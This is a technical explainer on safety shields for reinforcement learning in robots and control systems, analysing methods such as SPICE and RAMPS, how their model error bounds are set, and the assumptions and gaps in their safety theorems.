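Suppose the robot is at (2.13, 1.09) with velocity (−0.8, −0.7), moving down and to the left. If it coasts, its next two positions are (2.05, 1.02) and (1.97, 0.95). The first is safe because x ≥ 2, and the second because y ≤ 1. The straight line between them is also safe, because it reaches y = 1 at about x = 2.03, before the robot crosses x = 2.

SPICE rejects this path because no single piece contains both positions. The piece y ≤ 1 is out of the question, since the robot will be at y = 1.02 after one step whatever it does. The piece x ≥ 2 requires

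2.13 − 0.16 + 0.01aₓ ≥ 2,

so the shield imposes a horizontal acceleration of 3 on a robot that was in no danger.

Here the correction adds only one brief braking manoeuvre. It leaves the robot at (2.05, 1.02) with velocity (−0.5, −0.7), and coasting then takes it to (2.00, 0.95), inside the overlap of the two pieces. From there the robot can continue left under y ≤ 1, so the shield accepts the next proposal to coast.

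With a horizon of three and accelerations limited to 3, the shield finds no acceptable action in the same state, although coasting would have been safe. Even full braking in both relevant steps brings the robot to x = 1.98 in the third step, so no plan stays within the piece x ≥ 2, and the other piece still fails in the first step. A longer horizon normally helps a shield anticipate danger, but combined with the swap it also requires the robot to stay within a single piece for more steps.

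Planners that compute a robot's whole route handle the problem differently. *Discrete States-Based Trajectory Planning for Nonholonomic Robots* (2023) uses a rough initial path to assign each future position to one polygon, and requires the last position in each polygon to lie at the junction with the next. The assignment lets the robot change polygons within the horizon, and the junction requirement prevents the straight line between two safe positions from crossing an obstacle. *SANDO* (2026), a planner for unknown surroundings with moving obstacles, uses a mixed-integer QP to make the assignment. It builds its polyhedra around the segments of a path, so consecutive polyhedra overlap at the waypoint their segments share.

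A shield receives only one proposed action, with no route and no indication of which piece the policy is heading for. It could still use part of the idea by also considering plans that change piece once. With four pieces and five steps, it would have 52 cases to consider, compared with 4 under the swap and 1,024 without it. Plans that change piece would also need a junction requirement, because otherwise their paths could cut across corners.

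### How wide an overlap has to be

Like the swap, handling the pieces separately can lead SPICE to make unnecessary corrections. By Dijkstra's rule for "or", it can rule out safe actions when the model has an error.

SPICE can change an action even when every state is safe. Suppose the next state is x + a plus an error between −1 and 1, where a is the action, and the safe pieces are x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, which together cover every state. If x is 0 and the policy proposes 0.2, one QP requires a ≤ −1 and the other requires a ≥ 1. With a horizon of one, SPICE therefore executes 1, a correction of 0.8.

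The proof of SPICE's safety theorem still holds because it only requires the shield's condition to guarantee safety, not to be the least restrictive condition that does so.

Enough overlap between the pieces can remove the loss. Suppose the pieces are instead x ≤ 1 and x ≥ −1, which overlap over a width of 2. The two QPs then require a ≤ 0 and a ≥ 0, so every action satisfies at least one of them. Any narrower overlap leaves a gap, so in this example the overlap must be at least as wide as the full range of the error, from −1 to 1.

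Anderson and colleagues use a weaker condition, under which two polyhedra overlap if their intersection has positive volume, however thin it is. This rules out pieces that merely touch, but the shield can't switch smoothly from one piece to the next if the overlap is thinner than the range of the error. The system must also be inside the overlap at one of the time steps. The coasting robot passed through the overlap between two steps, so the shield didn't count the crossing.

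### Adding a piece that overlaps both

The appendix to the SPICE paper describes how to construct a third piece that bridges two pieces sharing only a face. The new piece is the convex hull (the smallest convex set containing a given set of points) of the shared face's corners and one interior point from each piece. Anderson and colleagues write that it lies entirely within the two old pieces, so adding it doesn't change the safe region.

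For some choices of points, the new piece extends outside the safe region. For example, an L-shaped safe region can be split into a tall rectangle, with x from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 3, and a wide one, with x from 1 to 3 and y from 0 to 1. They share the edge from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The designer could choose (0.5, 2.5) in the tall rectangle and (2.5, 0.5) in the wide one, since the construction only requires interior points. The new piece must contain the line segment between them, but its midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), is in neither rectangle.

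Unlike the swap and the separate treatment of the pieces, this error would make the shield less safe. The shield would treat (1.5, 1.5) as safe and could steer the system into it.

The construction works if the line between the two chosen points crosses the shared face. The plane of the face then cuts the new piece into two parts. Each part is the convex hull of the face and one of the points, so it lies inside the piece containing that point, because that piece is convex. If the line crosses the plane outside the shared face, the new piece always includes some unsafe states. A designer can avoid this by first picking a point in the middle of the face, then moving a short way into each piece along a line through that point.

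With the points (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 0.5), the line crosses the edge at (1, 0.5), and the new piece is a safe, kite-shaped region. It is 2 units wide at y = 0.5 but only 0.2 at y = 0.95, because it narrows to a point at each end of the edge. A robot that crosses near the end of the edge may therefore have too little overlap to allow for the model's error. The rectangle with x from 0 to 3 and y from 0 to 1 is a better choice here, because it also lies within the safe region and covers the edge at its full height.

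If two flat regions meet only at a corner, no added piece helps. Anderson and colleagues argue that any path between the regions passes arbitrarily close to unsafe states, so nobody could be sure the crossing is safe if there were even a slight disturbance or model error.

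## Where do the model and its error bound come from?

The earlier examples took the car's model and its largest error, 0.01, as given. SPICE and RAMPS start with neither. They learn a model from transitions (records of a state, an action and the next state) and then have to estimate how wrong the model can be.

### SPICE's training loop

SPICE starts with a random policy and an empty dataset. In the first round of training, or epoch, the policy acts on the real system without a shield, and SPICE trains the first model on the resulting transitions. From the second epoch on, the shield uses the latest model to check every action. Each epoch adds transitions to the dataset, and SPICE then refits the model to the whole dataset.

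The policy also learns from this model. In their experiments, Anderson and colleagues collected 10 episodes (complete runs of a task) from the real system for each model update, followed by 70 simulated episodes. The policy can therefore make many of its mistakes in simulation, where crashes are harmless. But a single error in the model can cause mistakes in both the policy and the shield at once.

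The model predicts only one step ahead, so it needs little data. Some rival methods train a neural network to estimate the long-term danger of an action, and that network needs examples of several unsafe runs before it can detect one. A one-step model of a car, however, can learn how the brakes work from safe driving alone, and the weakest precondition then determines which actions would lead to a crash.

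To protect the first epoch as well, Anderson and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious model based on expert knowledge and refining it as data arrive, but they leave this to future work.

### An approximation that is accurate only nearby

SPICE's learned model is piecewise linear, made of flat pieces joined at kinks. A, B and c come from a linear (first-order Taylor) approximation that matches the learned model's value and slopes at the current state and proposed action. This approximation differs from the learned model, which differs from the real system, so the shield's ε has to cover both errors together.

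Suppose the road starts to slope downhill at position 10, and beyond that point the slope adds 0.5(x − 10) to the car's velocity in each step. The car is at 9.95 with a velocity of 0.9, the speed limit is 1, and the horizon is two steps. After one step the car will be at 10.04 whatever action it takes, and in the second step the slope will add 0.02 to its velocity. Even if the learned model describes the slope perfectly, a linear approximation centred on 9.95 treats the whole road as flat.

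| Model used by the shield | Limit on a₀ | Limit on a₀ + a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat road, ε = 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Flat road, ε = 0.03 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Road with the slope, ε = 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With ε = 0.01, the shield would accept accelerations that add up to 0.8, and the car could reach 1.02. Raising ε to 0.03 covers the missing slope and makes the shield safe again. But the larger ε applies to both steps, and the slope affects only the second, so the shield now rejects plans that are safe under the full model.

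SPICE makes a new approximation after every step, so it would detect the slope at 10.04 and could still brake. Without brakes, a car that had accelerated by 0.8 would be moving at 0.98, the slope would raise its speed to exactly 1, and any upward error would push it over the limit.

For a smooth, curved model, the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance from its centre. With a horizon of five, the last prediction starts from a state four steps away. If the system covers the same distance in every step, the error there can be 16 times as large as the error one step away.

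The safety proof assumes that the approximation, with its error bound ε, contains the learned model's prediction for every action and every state that the system can reach within H steps. SPICE, however, calculates ε for a region close to the current state and the proposed action. This bound satisfies the assumption only if the system can't move far within H steps, and it must also hold for actions far from the proposed one, such as full braking when the policy has proposed full acceleration. Anderson and colleagues call this the most important limitation of SPICE, because it restricts how long the horizon can be.

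### One linear model for the whole system

RAMPS fits a single linear model to all the data. In the simpler of its two versions, the model is a regression that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A single linear model may be less accurate than a good local approximation, but RAMPS can compare its predictions directly with the real next states, so it has only one error to measure. The loop is otherwise similar to SPICE's. The shielded policy gathers data, and RAMPS periodically refits the model and ε.

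The second version uses a Koopman model, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman. The idea is to describe the state with additional numbers, chosen so that the longer list evolves linearly even though the original state does not. Take a system with two numbers, p and q, which change in each step according to

p := 0.9p and q := 0.5q + p².

The square makes this nonlinear. Now add a third number, r = p². Since p shrinks by a factor of 0.9, r shrinks by 0.81, and the system becomes

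p := 0.9p, q := 0.5q + r and r := 0.81r.

All three rules are linear. If p is 2 and q is 1, then r is 4, and the next values of p, q and r are 1.8, 4.5 and 3.24. The new r is still the square of the new p, so the shield could predict any number of steps by repeatedly multiplying by the same matrix.

Actions usually make the linear model inexact. If an action u also changes p, so that p := 0.9p + u, then the next value of r is 0.81r + 1.8pu + u². The last two terms are not linear in the state and the action, so a linear model can only approximate them, and the shield still needs an error bound.

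For most systems nobody knows the right extra numbers in advance, so RAMPS trains a neural network to find them. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a fixed list containing the original state, a constant and 64 to 256 functions that each measure closeness to one point in the state space. Because the original numbers stay in the list, a limit on height or speed remains a linear inequality. For requirements that are not linear, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman-Based Linear MPC for Safe Control using Control Barrier Functions*, add the barrier function to the system before they lift it. This turns their nonlinear planning problem into a QP, and they tested the QP on a simulated robot navigation task.

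A better model also gives the policy more freedom, because a smaller ε tightens the constraints less. Ambadkar and colleagues found that the plain regression had larger error bounds than the Koopman model and led to larger corrections. On a simulated running robot, the regression kept violations very low, but the policy earned less reward.

### Setting ε from held-out errors

RAMPS estimates ε by testing the model on transitions held out of its training. For each transition, it records the largest prediction error in any component of the state. Ambadkar and colleagues describe ε in one place as the largest of these errors, but their theorem about the model's accuracy uses a quantile, and their experiments support using the 99th percentile. With 1,000 held-out transitions, that is the 990th smallest error.

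A quantile is less sensitive to outliers than a maximum. In Kushwaha and Biron's data, a drone's heading once crossed from π to −π, which looked like a jump of 6.15 radians in a single step. If such a record determines ε, the shield may reject every action. But with the 99th percentile, about one prediction in a hundred will have a larger error than the shield allows for, even if future transitions resemble the held-out ones.

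RAMPS applies the same ε to every component, so the least predictable one determines the tightening for all. If the model predicts a robot's forward speed to within 0.01 but one joint's velocity only to within 0.2, the shield uses 0.2 for both. Kushwaha and Biron avoid this by measuring the error separately for each constraint. Their filter looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't need an estimate of how errors in other components spread.

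Ambadkar and colleagues tested how much ε matters by removing the tightening from RAMPS, and found continuous violations whatever the other settings. This is plausible because, if the policy keeps driving the system towards a limit, the closest allowed action lies on the edge of the constraints, where even a small error can cross the limit.

The decay parameter λ doesn't prevent this. Suppose the car starts with a margin of 0.1 below the speed limit, λ is 0.5, and the shield ignores errors. The policy can use up half of the remaining margin in every step, so after four steps the predicted margin can be as low as 0.006, less than the possible error of 0.01. With λ = 0.9, the predicted margin can still fall below 0.01, but it takes 22 steps.

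In the experiments, RAMPS needed the 99th percentile for both safety and high reward, even though a lower percentile leaves the policy freer to pursue reward. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this to a more stable learning environment.

### Why a bound measured on past data can fail

Held-out errors measure the model's accuracy on states and actions like those in the dataset. The policy that collected the dataset soon changes, because training updates it and each new shield corrects it differently. The new policy visits other states and chooses other actions, where the model may be much less accurate. We also cannot measure the final system's errors before choosing the error bound ε, because ε affects which actions the shield allows, and those actions determine which errors ε has to cover.

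Kushwaha and Biron measured how well error margins for Koopman models hold up when the policy changes. They set each constraint's margin, which serves as the tightening, at the 95th percentile of its held-out errors. On new episodes of the policy that had collected the data, the margin covered 94 to 96 per cent of the errors. On policies trained later, coverage fell as low as 3 per cent for simulated quadrotor drones and 0.2 per cent for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Coverage was lower for policies whose actions differed more from those of the collection policy.

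They traced the failure to data in which the actions depended almost entirely on the state. Suppose the real system follows x := x + 0.1a, and the collection policy always chooses a = −2x. Every recorded next state is 0.8x. The correct model fits these data perfectly, but so do x := 0.8x, in which actions have no effect, and x := 0.6x − 0.1a, in which they have the opposite effect. Held-out data from the same policy can't show which model is correct. At x = 1 with a = 1, the system moves to 1.1, but the last model predicts 0.5.

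The real collection policies included too little random variation. In one case the random variation had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with about 0.11 for the actions overall, so only about 3 per cent of the variance in the actions was independent of the state. On the 3D quadrotor, the estimated effects of the four motors on vertical velocity were off by +37, +352, +92 and −238 per cent, so the last estimate had the wrong sign. A shield uses these estimates to decide which correction will keep the system safe.

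### Better data and changing margins

The main remedy is to make the collection policy's actions more random. Kushwaha and Biron raised the standard deviation of the random variation to 0.3, which reduced the errors in the 3D quadrotor's motor effects to between −25 and +12 per cent. They then refitted all their models fitted to policy-collected data with this change, and also corrected the treatment of angles and split the held-out data by episode. The table shows the median share of errors that the margins covered on later policies, against a target of 95 per cent.

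| Task | Little variation | More variation |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor 2D, stabilisation | 72% | 96% |
| Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 54% | 88% |
| Quadrotor 3D, stabilisation | 80% | 96% |
| Quadrotor 3D, tracking | 31% | 93% |
| Walker | 23% | 64% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 53% |

Measuring the errors again on a new policy, without refitting the model, restored coverage but made the margins 5 to 13 times as large. For one altitude constraint, the largest correction available in a step was then only 0.71 times the margin, so the motors could not deliver the correction the filter required. Fitting a new model to the new policy's data worked much better and gave 96 per cent coverage.

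This last result favours the periodic refitting in SPICE and RAMPS, though each new bound still describes the policy that has just gathered the data. SPICE has the further advantage that its first policy is random and its dataset keeps those early transitions, so the dangerous unshielded epoch also supplies the varied actions that a model needs.

Walker and HalfCheetah remained well below the target, probably because the chosen functions describe the contact between feet and ground poorly. For these two robots, Kushwaha and Biron also adjusted the margin ρ after every training step:

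ρ := ρ + γ(0.95 − s),

where s is 1 if the margin covered the latest error and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small constant. A miss raises the margin by 0.95γ and a hit lowers it by 0.05γ, so one miss cancels out 19 hits and long-run coverage settles near 95 per cent. With a fixed margin, Walker broke its speed limit in 31.9 per cent of steps and HalfCheetah in 72.3 per cent. With the changing margin, the figures were 2.4 and 0.0 per cent.

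However, an error larger than the margin affects safety only when the system is so close to a limit that the filter needs the whole margin. The system was that close in at most 3 per cent of steps for the quadrotors but 99 per cent for HalfCheetah, because running fast means staying close to the speed limit.

Kushwaha and Biron therefore also tested safety directly. They froze each trained policy, multiplied its original margins by 8 and ran 300 new episodes. A factor passed if at most 8 episodes were unsafe. After a pass, they repeated the test with factors of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 in turn, stopping at the first failure and keeping the last factor that passed. For CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, they ran a second series starting at 1, because very large margins left no action that satisfied all the constraints. Of 80 policies, 68 passed at some factor, and none of those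 was unsafe in more than 4 per cent of 200 further episodes.

The quadrotor policies trained with the main method passed even without a margin. On Walker, the corresponding policies needed two or four times the original margins. Their average return (total reward per episode) fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because they moved slowly. The test needs no assumption about the model, but it applies only to a frozen policy, so it can't protect the system during training.

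### Keeping to states that the model knows

A shield can avoid unfamiliar states instead of finding an ε for them. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a filter called UPSi. Its model has five neural networks, each predicting the next state and the amount of random noise in it. Their predictions should be similar where data are plentiful and tend to differ where data are scarce.

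UPSi measures certainty as the noise variance divided by the sum of the noise variance and the variance between the networks' predictions, averaged over the components of the state. With a noise variance of 0.01, certainty is 0.91 if the variance between predictions is 0.001, and 0.5 if it is 0.01. The filter accepts a plan only if it meets the usual safety constraints and certainty stays above a threshold along the whole predicted path. The threshold was 0.9 for a pendulum and a drone and 0.7 for a cart with a pole. This also stops the optimiser from exploiting model errors that make a plan look better than it is. The method assumes that the networks are accurate when their predictions agree, although all five can make the same error.

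UPSi also handles linearisation differently from SPICE. It surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid of possible states and makes a new linear approximation at the centre of each ellipsoid. It then enlarges the next ellipsoid by a bound on the approximation's error. Part of this bound grows with the square of the current ellipsoid's radius, so it depends on how uncertain the predicted state is rather than how far the system travels. If a car will move 4 metres within the horizon but its position is uncertain by only 0.1 metres, the uncertainty is 40 times smaller than the distance travelled, and this part of the bound is 1,600 times smaller than if it grew with the square of that distance.

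The ellipsoids consistently contained the states from 100,000 simulated runs of the cart-pole system. But this test used known values for the system's noise and curvature, which are rarely available. For the training experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues left out the linearisation error and required certainty only along the central path. They acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantees.

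They compared this simplified version with XMPSC, an earlier filter that uses the same kind of model but has no certainty constraint. UPSi had fewer violations during training, especially on the cart and the drone, and failed less often to find an acceptable plan:

| | Pendulum | Cart with pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps without a solution, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a solution, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
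| Average time per calculation, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.68 s | 10.0–25.8 s |

The calculation times come from the new linear approximations, whose centres depend on the actions that the filter is still choosing. This makes the problem nonlinear, so a single QP can't solve it. Ten seconds per command is too slow for a drone, whereas RAMPS needed less than half a millisecond per step on average for robots with far more state variables. Unlike SPICE, UPSi also requires an initial controller that keeps the system safe near its starting states while gathering the first data.

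### When the system itself changes

A model can also become wrong because the system has changed, for example when a robot picks up a load or drives onto ice. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, address changes in quantities such as mass and friction that the policy can't observe. They train a set of neural networks in advance, g₁ to gₖ, and predict the next state as a weighted sum,

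b₁g₁(x, u) + … + bₖgₖ(x, u).

While the robot runs, least squares finds the weights that best fit its recent transitions. The networks stay fixed, so adapting to a new friction level means solving for these k weights instead of retraining a model. The policy also takes the weights as input, so it can adjust its behaviour to them.

The shield draws several candidate actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and discards those that would lead too close to danger. Its safety margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to bound the next one. With 99 past errors and an allowed failure rate of 5 per cent, the bound is the 95th smallest error. An adaptive version adjusts the bound as conditions change. Kwon and colleagues report that the shield balances reward and safety better than the methods they compared it with, including under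 conditions absent from training. Their safety target is a low average rate of violations, which is weaker than SPICE's requirement that each of the next H states be safe.

A small change in a system can make a fixed margin inadequate. When Kushwaha and Biron made their 3D quadrotor 5 per cent heavier, it violated the altitude limit in every episode under their main method. Replacing the Koopman model with the simulator's own physical model, still set to the original weight, made no difference. The thrust could vary by only 10 per cent around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of the available correction. Larger margins helped because they made the filter intervene earlier. With margins chosen in tests that included the heavier drone, between 0 and 16 per cent of its episodes were still unsafe.

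## What exactly is guaranteed, and under which assumptions?

SPICE and RAMPS guarantee that the system stays in the safe region if some action satisfies the shield's constraints at every step and every model error stays within ε. The probabilities in their theorems measure only how likely the errors are to stay within ε.

### SPICE's theorem and its proof

Anderson and colleagues assume that in any single step, the model's error exceeds ε with probability below δ. By their Theorem 1, if a system starts in a safe state and executes only the shield's actions, its state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^i, for any i up to the horizon H. The theorem holds for any policy.

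The proof begins with the case where no error exceeds ε. By definition, if a weakest precondition holds, the condition on the next state holds for every outcome the shield's model allows. The shield eliminates H future states, and each elimination preserves this guarantee, so actions that satisfy the final constraints keep all H states safe.

Only the last part of the argument is probabilistic. In each step, the error stays within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, so it stays within ε in all of the first i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^i. We can multiply the probabilities because the assumption covers every state and action, so the next step has at most a δ chance of an error above ε, whatever has happened so far.

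This is a much stronger assumption than "99 per cent of the errors in our data are small". Suppose a model of a car is accurate on dry road but badly wrong on ice, which covers 1 per cent of the route. Over the whole route, 99 per cent of the errors are small, but nearly every error on the ice is large, so the assumption fails for δ = 0.01. In a system without randomness, the error for a given state and action is either always within ε or never, so any δ below 1 requires the bound to hold everywhere.

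The theorem also assumes that the linear approximation stays within its error bound of the learned model. Anderson and colleagues use the same symbol ε for this error and for the learned model's own error, but the shield has to allow for their sum. If each error can reach 0.01, the limits in the car example tighten from a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8 to a₀ ≤ 0.8 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.6.

### Why a safe start is not enough

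The main text of the SPICE paper states the theorem with only the requirement that the first state be safe. Taken literally, this version is false. The car that was 11 metres from a wall at 5 metres per second was in a safe state, but it could no longer brake in time. With a perfect model, δ could be as small as we like, so with a horizon of three the theorem would guarantee near-certain safety after three steps, even though the car hits the wall in the third step.

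The appendix replaces "safe" with a stricter condition called realizable safety. A state has realizable safety if some sequence of H actions takes the real system only through states where the shield's constraints have a solution. The car near the wall doesn't meet this condition, so the corrected theorem gives no guarantee for it.

Even realizable safety is slightly too weak an assumption, because the shield may not follow the safe sequence of actions that exists. For example, the car without brakes has realizable safety at a speed of 0.9 with a horizon of two, since it could coast and always have an acceptable action. But if the policy proposes an acceleration of 1, the shield returns 0.8, which, as we saw, can leave no acceptable action at the next step. The proof therefore requires the constraints to have a solution at every state the shielded system reaches.

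When the constraints have no solution, the backup controller acts, and the theorem doesn't cover its actions. Anderson and colleagues' claim that violations can occur only when the model is incorrect therefore holds only while the constraints have a solution. They report in their appendix that the backup controller could not always guarantee safety.

### What the bound is worth in numbers

SPICE's experiments used a horizon of five steps. To guarantee that the state after five steps is safe with probability at least 0.99, (1 − δ)^5 must be at least 0.99, so δ can be at most about 0.002. This means the model can exceed its error bound in at most about one step in 500.

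An episode can last far longer than five steps. If the constraints continue to have a solution, the same argument extends to any number of steps, but with δ = 0.002 the bound falls to 0.135 after 1,000 steps. A bound of 0.99 over 1,000 steps would need a δ of about 0.00001.

Anderson and colleagues also give a formula for choosing δ, but it can't be right. For an acceptable failure probability d, it allows any δ below 1 − (1 − d)/exp(H − 1). With d = 0.01 and H = 5, this limit is about 0.98, so a model could exceed its error bound in 98 per cent of steps. Theorem 1 would then guarantee safety after five steps with a probability of only about two in a billion. The formula also allows a worse model as the horizon grows, even though a longer horizon gives errors more chances to occur. The theorem implies δ ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^(1/H) instead, which gives the 0.002 above. The mistake doesn't affect the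 theorem, because the proof never uses the formula.

### RAMPS's guarantee for as long as the conditions hold

Ambadkar and colleagues give a deterministic guarantee in Theorem 1. If the system starts in the safe region, the shield's QP has a solution at every step, and no error exceeds ε, then the system stays in the safe region forever. They prove this by induction, since each solution keeps the next state safe and the shield then solves a new QP from that state.

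The theorem has a gap when an action takes more than one step to affect a constraint, because RAMPS as published does not constrain the steps before that. Suppose a robot is 0.05 from a wall and approaching at a speed of 1, with time steps of 0.1 and no model error. It will be 0.05 past the wall after one step whatever it does. RAMPS first constrains the position at step 2, and with λ = 0.5 a deceleration of 16.25 satisfies that constraint. If the robot can decelerate that hard, the QP has a solution, but the next state is still unsafe. The theorem must therefore also assume that the first few states, which no action can influence, are safe. Later states don't need this assumption because earlier QPs have already constrained them.

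The theorem requires the QP to have a solution at every time step. Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this in advance, and they report that the QP had a solution in over 98 per cent of steps. If 2 per cent of steps have none, the backup controller acts in about 20 steps of a 1,000-step run.

Different versions of RAMPS averaged 25 to 69 violations during training on the pendulum and 11 to 154 on the simulated humanoid. RAMPS never used the backup controller on either task, so lack of a solution can't explain these violations. They must have happened before RAMPS had its first model, or because another assumption failed, most obviously the error bound.

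### How likely is an error above ε?

RAMPS sets ε at a quantile q of the errors on N held-out transitions. Theorem 2 states that the next error exceeds this ε with probability at most

1 − q + 1/(2N)^(1/3) + 1/(4 · 2^(1/3) · N^(2/3)).

The first term, 1 − q, is the share of errors the designer chose to leave out. The other two terms allow for the chance that the held-out sample was unrepresentative, and they shrink slowly as N grows. With q = 0.99 and N = 10,000 transitions, the total is 0.01 + 0.0368 + 0.0004, or about 0.047.

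Corollary 1 combines the two theorems. If δ is the bound from Theorem 2 and the QP has a solution at each of K steps, the system stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − Kδ. This is a union bound, which simply adds up the failure probabilities of the individual steps. Its value for q = 0.99 depends on the number of transitions:

| Held-out transitions | Failure bound per step | Safety bound over 5 steps | Last step with a bound above zero |
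|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.54 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.047 | 0.76 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.018 | 0.91 | 55 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0.95 | 99 |

With 10,000 transitions, the corollary guarantees nothing from step 22 onwards. Even unlimited data would not extend the guarantee to step 100, because the 99th percentile leaves out one error in a hundred.

Part of this weakness comes from the proof. Theorem 2 assumes that the errors are independent draws from the same distribution and that no two are equal. Under these assumptions, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 10,001 places when ranked with the 10,000 held-out errors. It exceeds the 9,900th smallest held-out error only if it takes one of the top 101 places, which happens with probability 0.0101. The bound of 0.047 is therefore almost five times too high, but a tighter proof would extend the corollary only to step 99.

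The assumption of a common distribution is a bigger problem, because the held-out errors come from an earlier policy, and Kushwaha and Biron's margins often failed when the policy changed. If the new policy's errors follow a different distribution, Theorem 2 doesn't apply, however many transitions the designer holds out. SPICE's assumption avoids this problem in theory because it covers every state and action, but no finite dataset can confirm that the assumption holds.

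### A weak bound does not mean an unsafe system

These bounds count every error above ε as a failure, even if it causes no violation. Suppose the car's speed is 0.9 and the policy proposes an acceleration of 0.2. The model predicts a speed of 0.92, so only an upward error of more than 0.08, eight times ε, would break the speed limit. With a policy this cautious, the car could drive for a very long time without a violation, but the bound would be as weak as for any other policy.

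By contrast, if a policy always proposes an acceleration of 1 and the car can brake, the shield holds the predicted speed at 0.99, and any upward error above 0.01 breaks the limit. If 1 per cent of errors are larger than 0.01 and half of those are upward, we would expect five violations in 1,000 steps, and the chance of having none is below 1 per cent. A bound near zero is therefore close to the truth. The bound is the same for both policies because it doesn't account for how close each drives to the limit.

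Li and Bastani (2019) point out in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* that no guarantee over an unlimited time is possible if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large. Their shield allows the policy to act only if a backup controller could still recover afterwards by steering the system to a resting point. To check this, they simulate the backup controller many times and draw a box around the simulated states at each step.

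With 1,500 simulations, four state variables and a 1 per cent chance of an unlucky sample, Li and Bastani's formula guarantees only that each box contains about 84 per cent of future states. But in their experiments, the shield kept a cart-pole and two kinds of moving particle safe in every run. They attribute the difference to their controller's caution. The experiments were also easier than the conditions the theory allows, since the random disturbances never exceeded 0.01. They ran each system 150 times, using 50 scenarios and three random seeds, so seeing no failures would still be plausible if the long-term failure rate were about 2 per cent.

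### Risk per step and risk per run

A limit on the risk of each step doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, in each of which the policy can choose a safe action or one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The total risk must not exceed 10 per cent, so the policy may take the risky action only once. Their shield allows an action if the safest possible behaviour afterwards would keep the risk from that point on within the limit. It therefore allows the risky action in every step, and a policy that always chooses it has a 34 per cent chance of disaster.

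Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield can't fully solve the problem by keeping a record of the risks already taken. Suppose a system goes left or right with equal probability. On each side, the policy can choose a safe action or one that certainly leads to disaster, and the total risk may be at most 50 per cent. A policy that chooses the dangerous action on only one side is therefore acceptable, whichever side that is. A shield that never interferes with such policies must allow the dangerous action on both sides, so it also allows a policy that always chooses it and always ends in disaster. The shield's record covers only the side where the system landed, so the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the other.

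Therefore, no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. Alshiekh and colleagues required minimum interference, which is possible only when safety is absolute. Heck and colleagues still build safe shields that interfere much less than the most cautious ones, but these shields may need many recorded histories and apply to systems with finitely many states.

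SPICE and RAMPS don't track risk during a run, so their designers have to divide the acceptable risk among the steps in advance. If the total is 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, each step is allowed about 0.001 per cent.

*Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics*, by Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, presents SPARKD, a later shield with an even shorter guarantee. SPARKD combines SPICE's weakest preconditions with a Koopman model. When the constraints on later steps would leave no solution, it can relax them at a high penalty. If it does not relax the first-step constraints, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee covers all H steps, with probability (1 − δ)^H, only if SPARKD relaxes nothing. The one-step guarantee alone does not rule out a later crash, since the car heading for the wall meets the one-step condition twice before it crashes.

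### What every guarantee takes for granted

All these theorems apply only to the safety requirement as the designer wrote it. In one of SPARKD's test tasks, a car must stay out of a square obstacle with x and y between 1 and 2. The car's state contains a single position, so a car centred at x = 0.95 counts as safe even if its body extends 0.1 to each side and hits the obstacle. The designer has to enlarge the obstacle to account for the car's size. In SafeHopper, a hopping-robot task, the safety requirement limits only the robot's velocity, so a robot that falls over slowly enough still satisfies it.

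The theorems also assume that the system executes the actions the shield sends. A larger ε can account for small deviations. If the car's acceleration can differ from the command by 0.05, its speed after one step can differ by another 0.005. Raising ε to 0.015 covers this and lowers the limits to a₀ ≤ 0.85 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.7. An ε derived from recorded commands and the states that followed them already includes such deviations.

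A delay can be more dangerous. Suppose every command takes effect one step late, the car's speed is 0.9 with no acceleration pending, and the policy keeps proposing an acceleration of 1. The shield allows only 0.9. One step later the speed is still 0.9, so the shield allows an acceleration of 0.9 again. The two commands then raise the speed to 0.99 and 1.08, which breaks the limit even if there is no other error. To prevent this, the model's state has to include the pending command.

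Sensors and actuators can also fail completely, though rarely. Könighofer and colleagues recommend giving these failures a probability in the model, because they consider a model without them too optimistic and one in which sensors always fail too pessimistic to be useful. If the shield can observe only part of the state, computing the best policy is hard or even undecidable (no algorithm can solve every case). A shield can still be safe if it allows only actions known to be safe in every state the system might be in.

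### Errors in the measured state

Every constraint starts from the current state, so a wrong measurement shifts all of them. Suppose the car's speedometer reads 0.9 but can be off by 0.02 in either direction. The worst case is a true speed of 0.92, which gives

0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1,

or a₀ ≤ 0.7 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.6. With an exact speedometer, the limits were 0.9 and 0.8.

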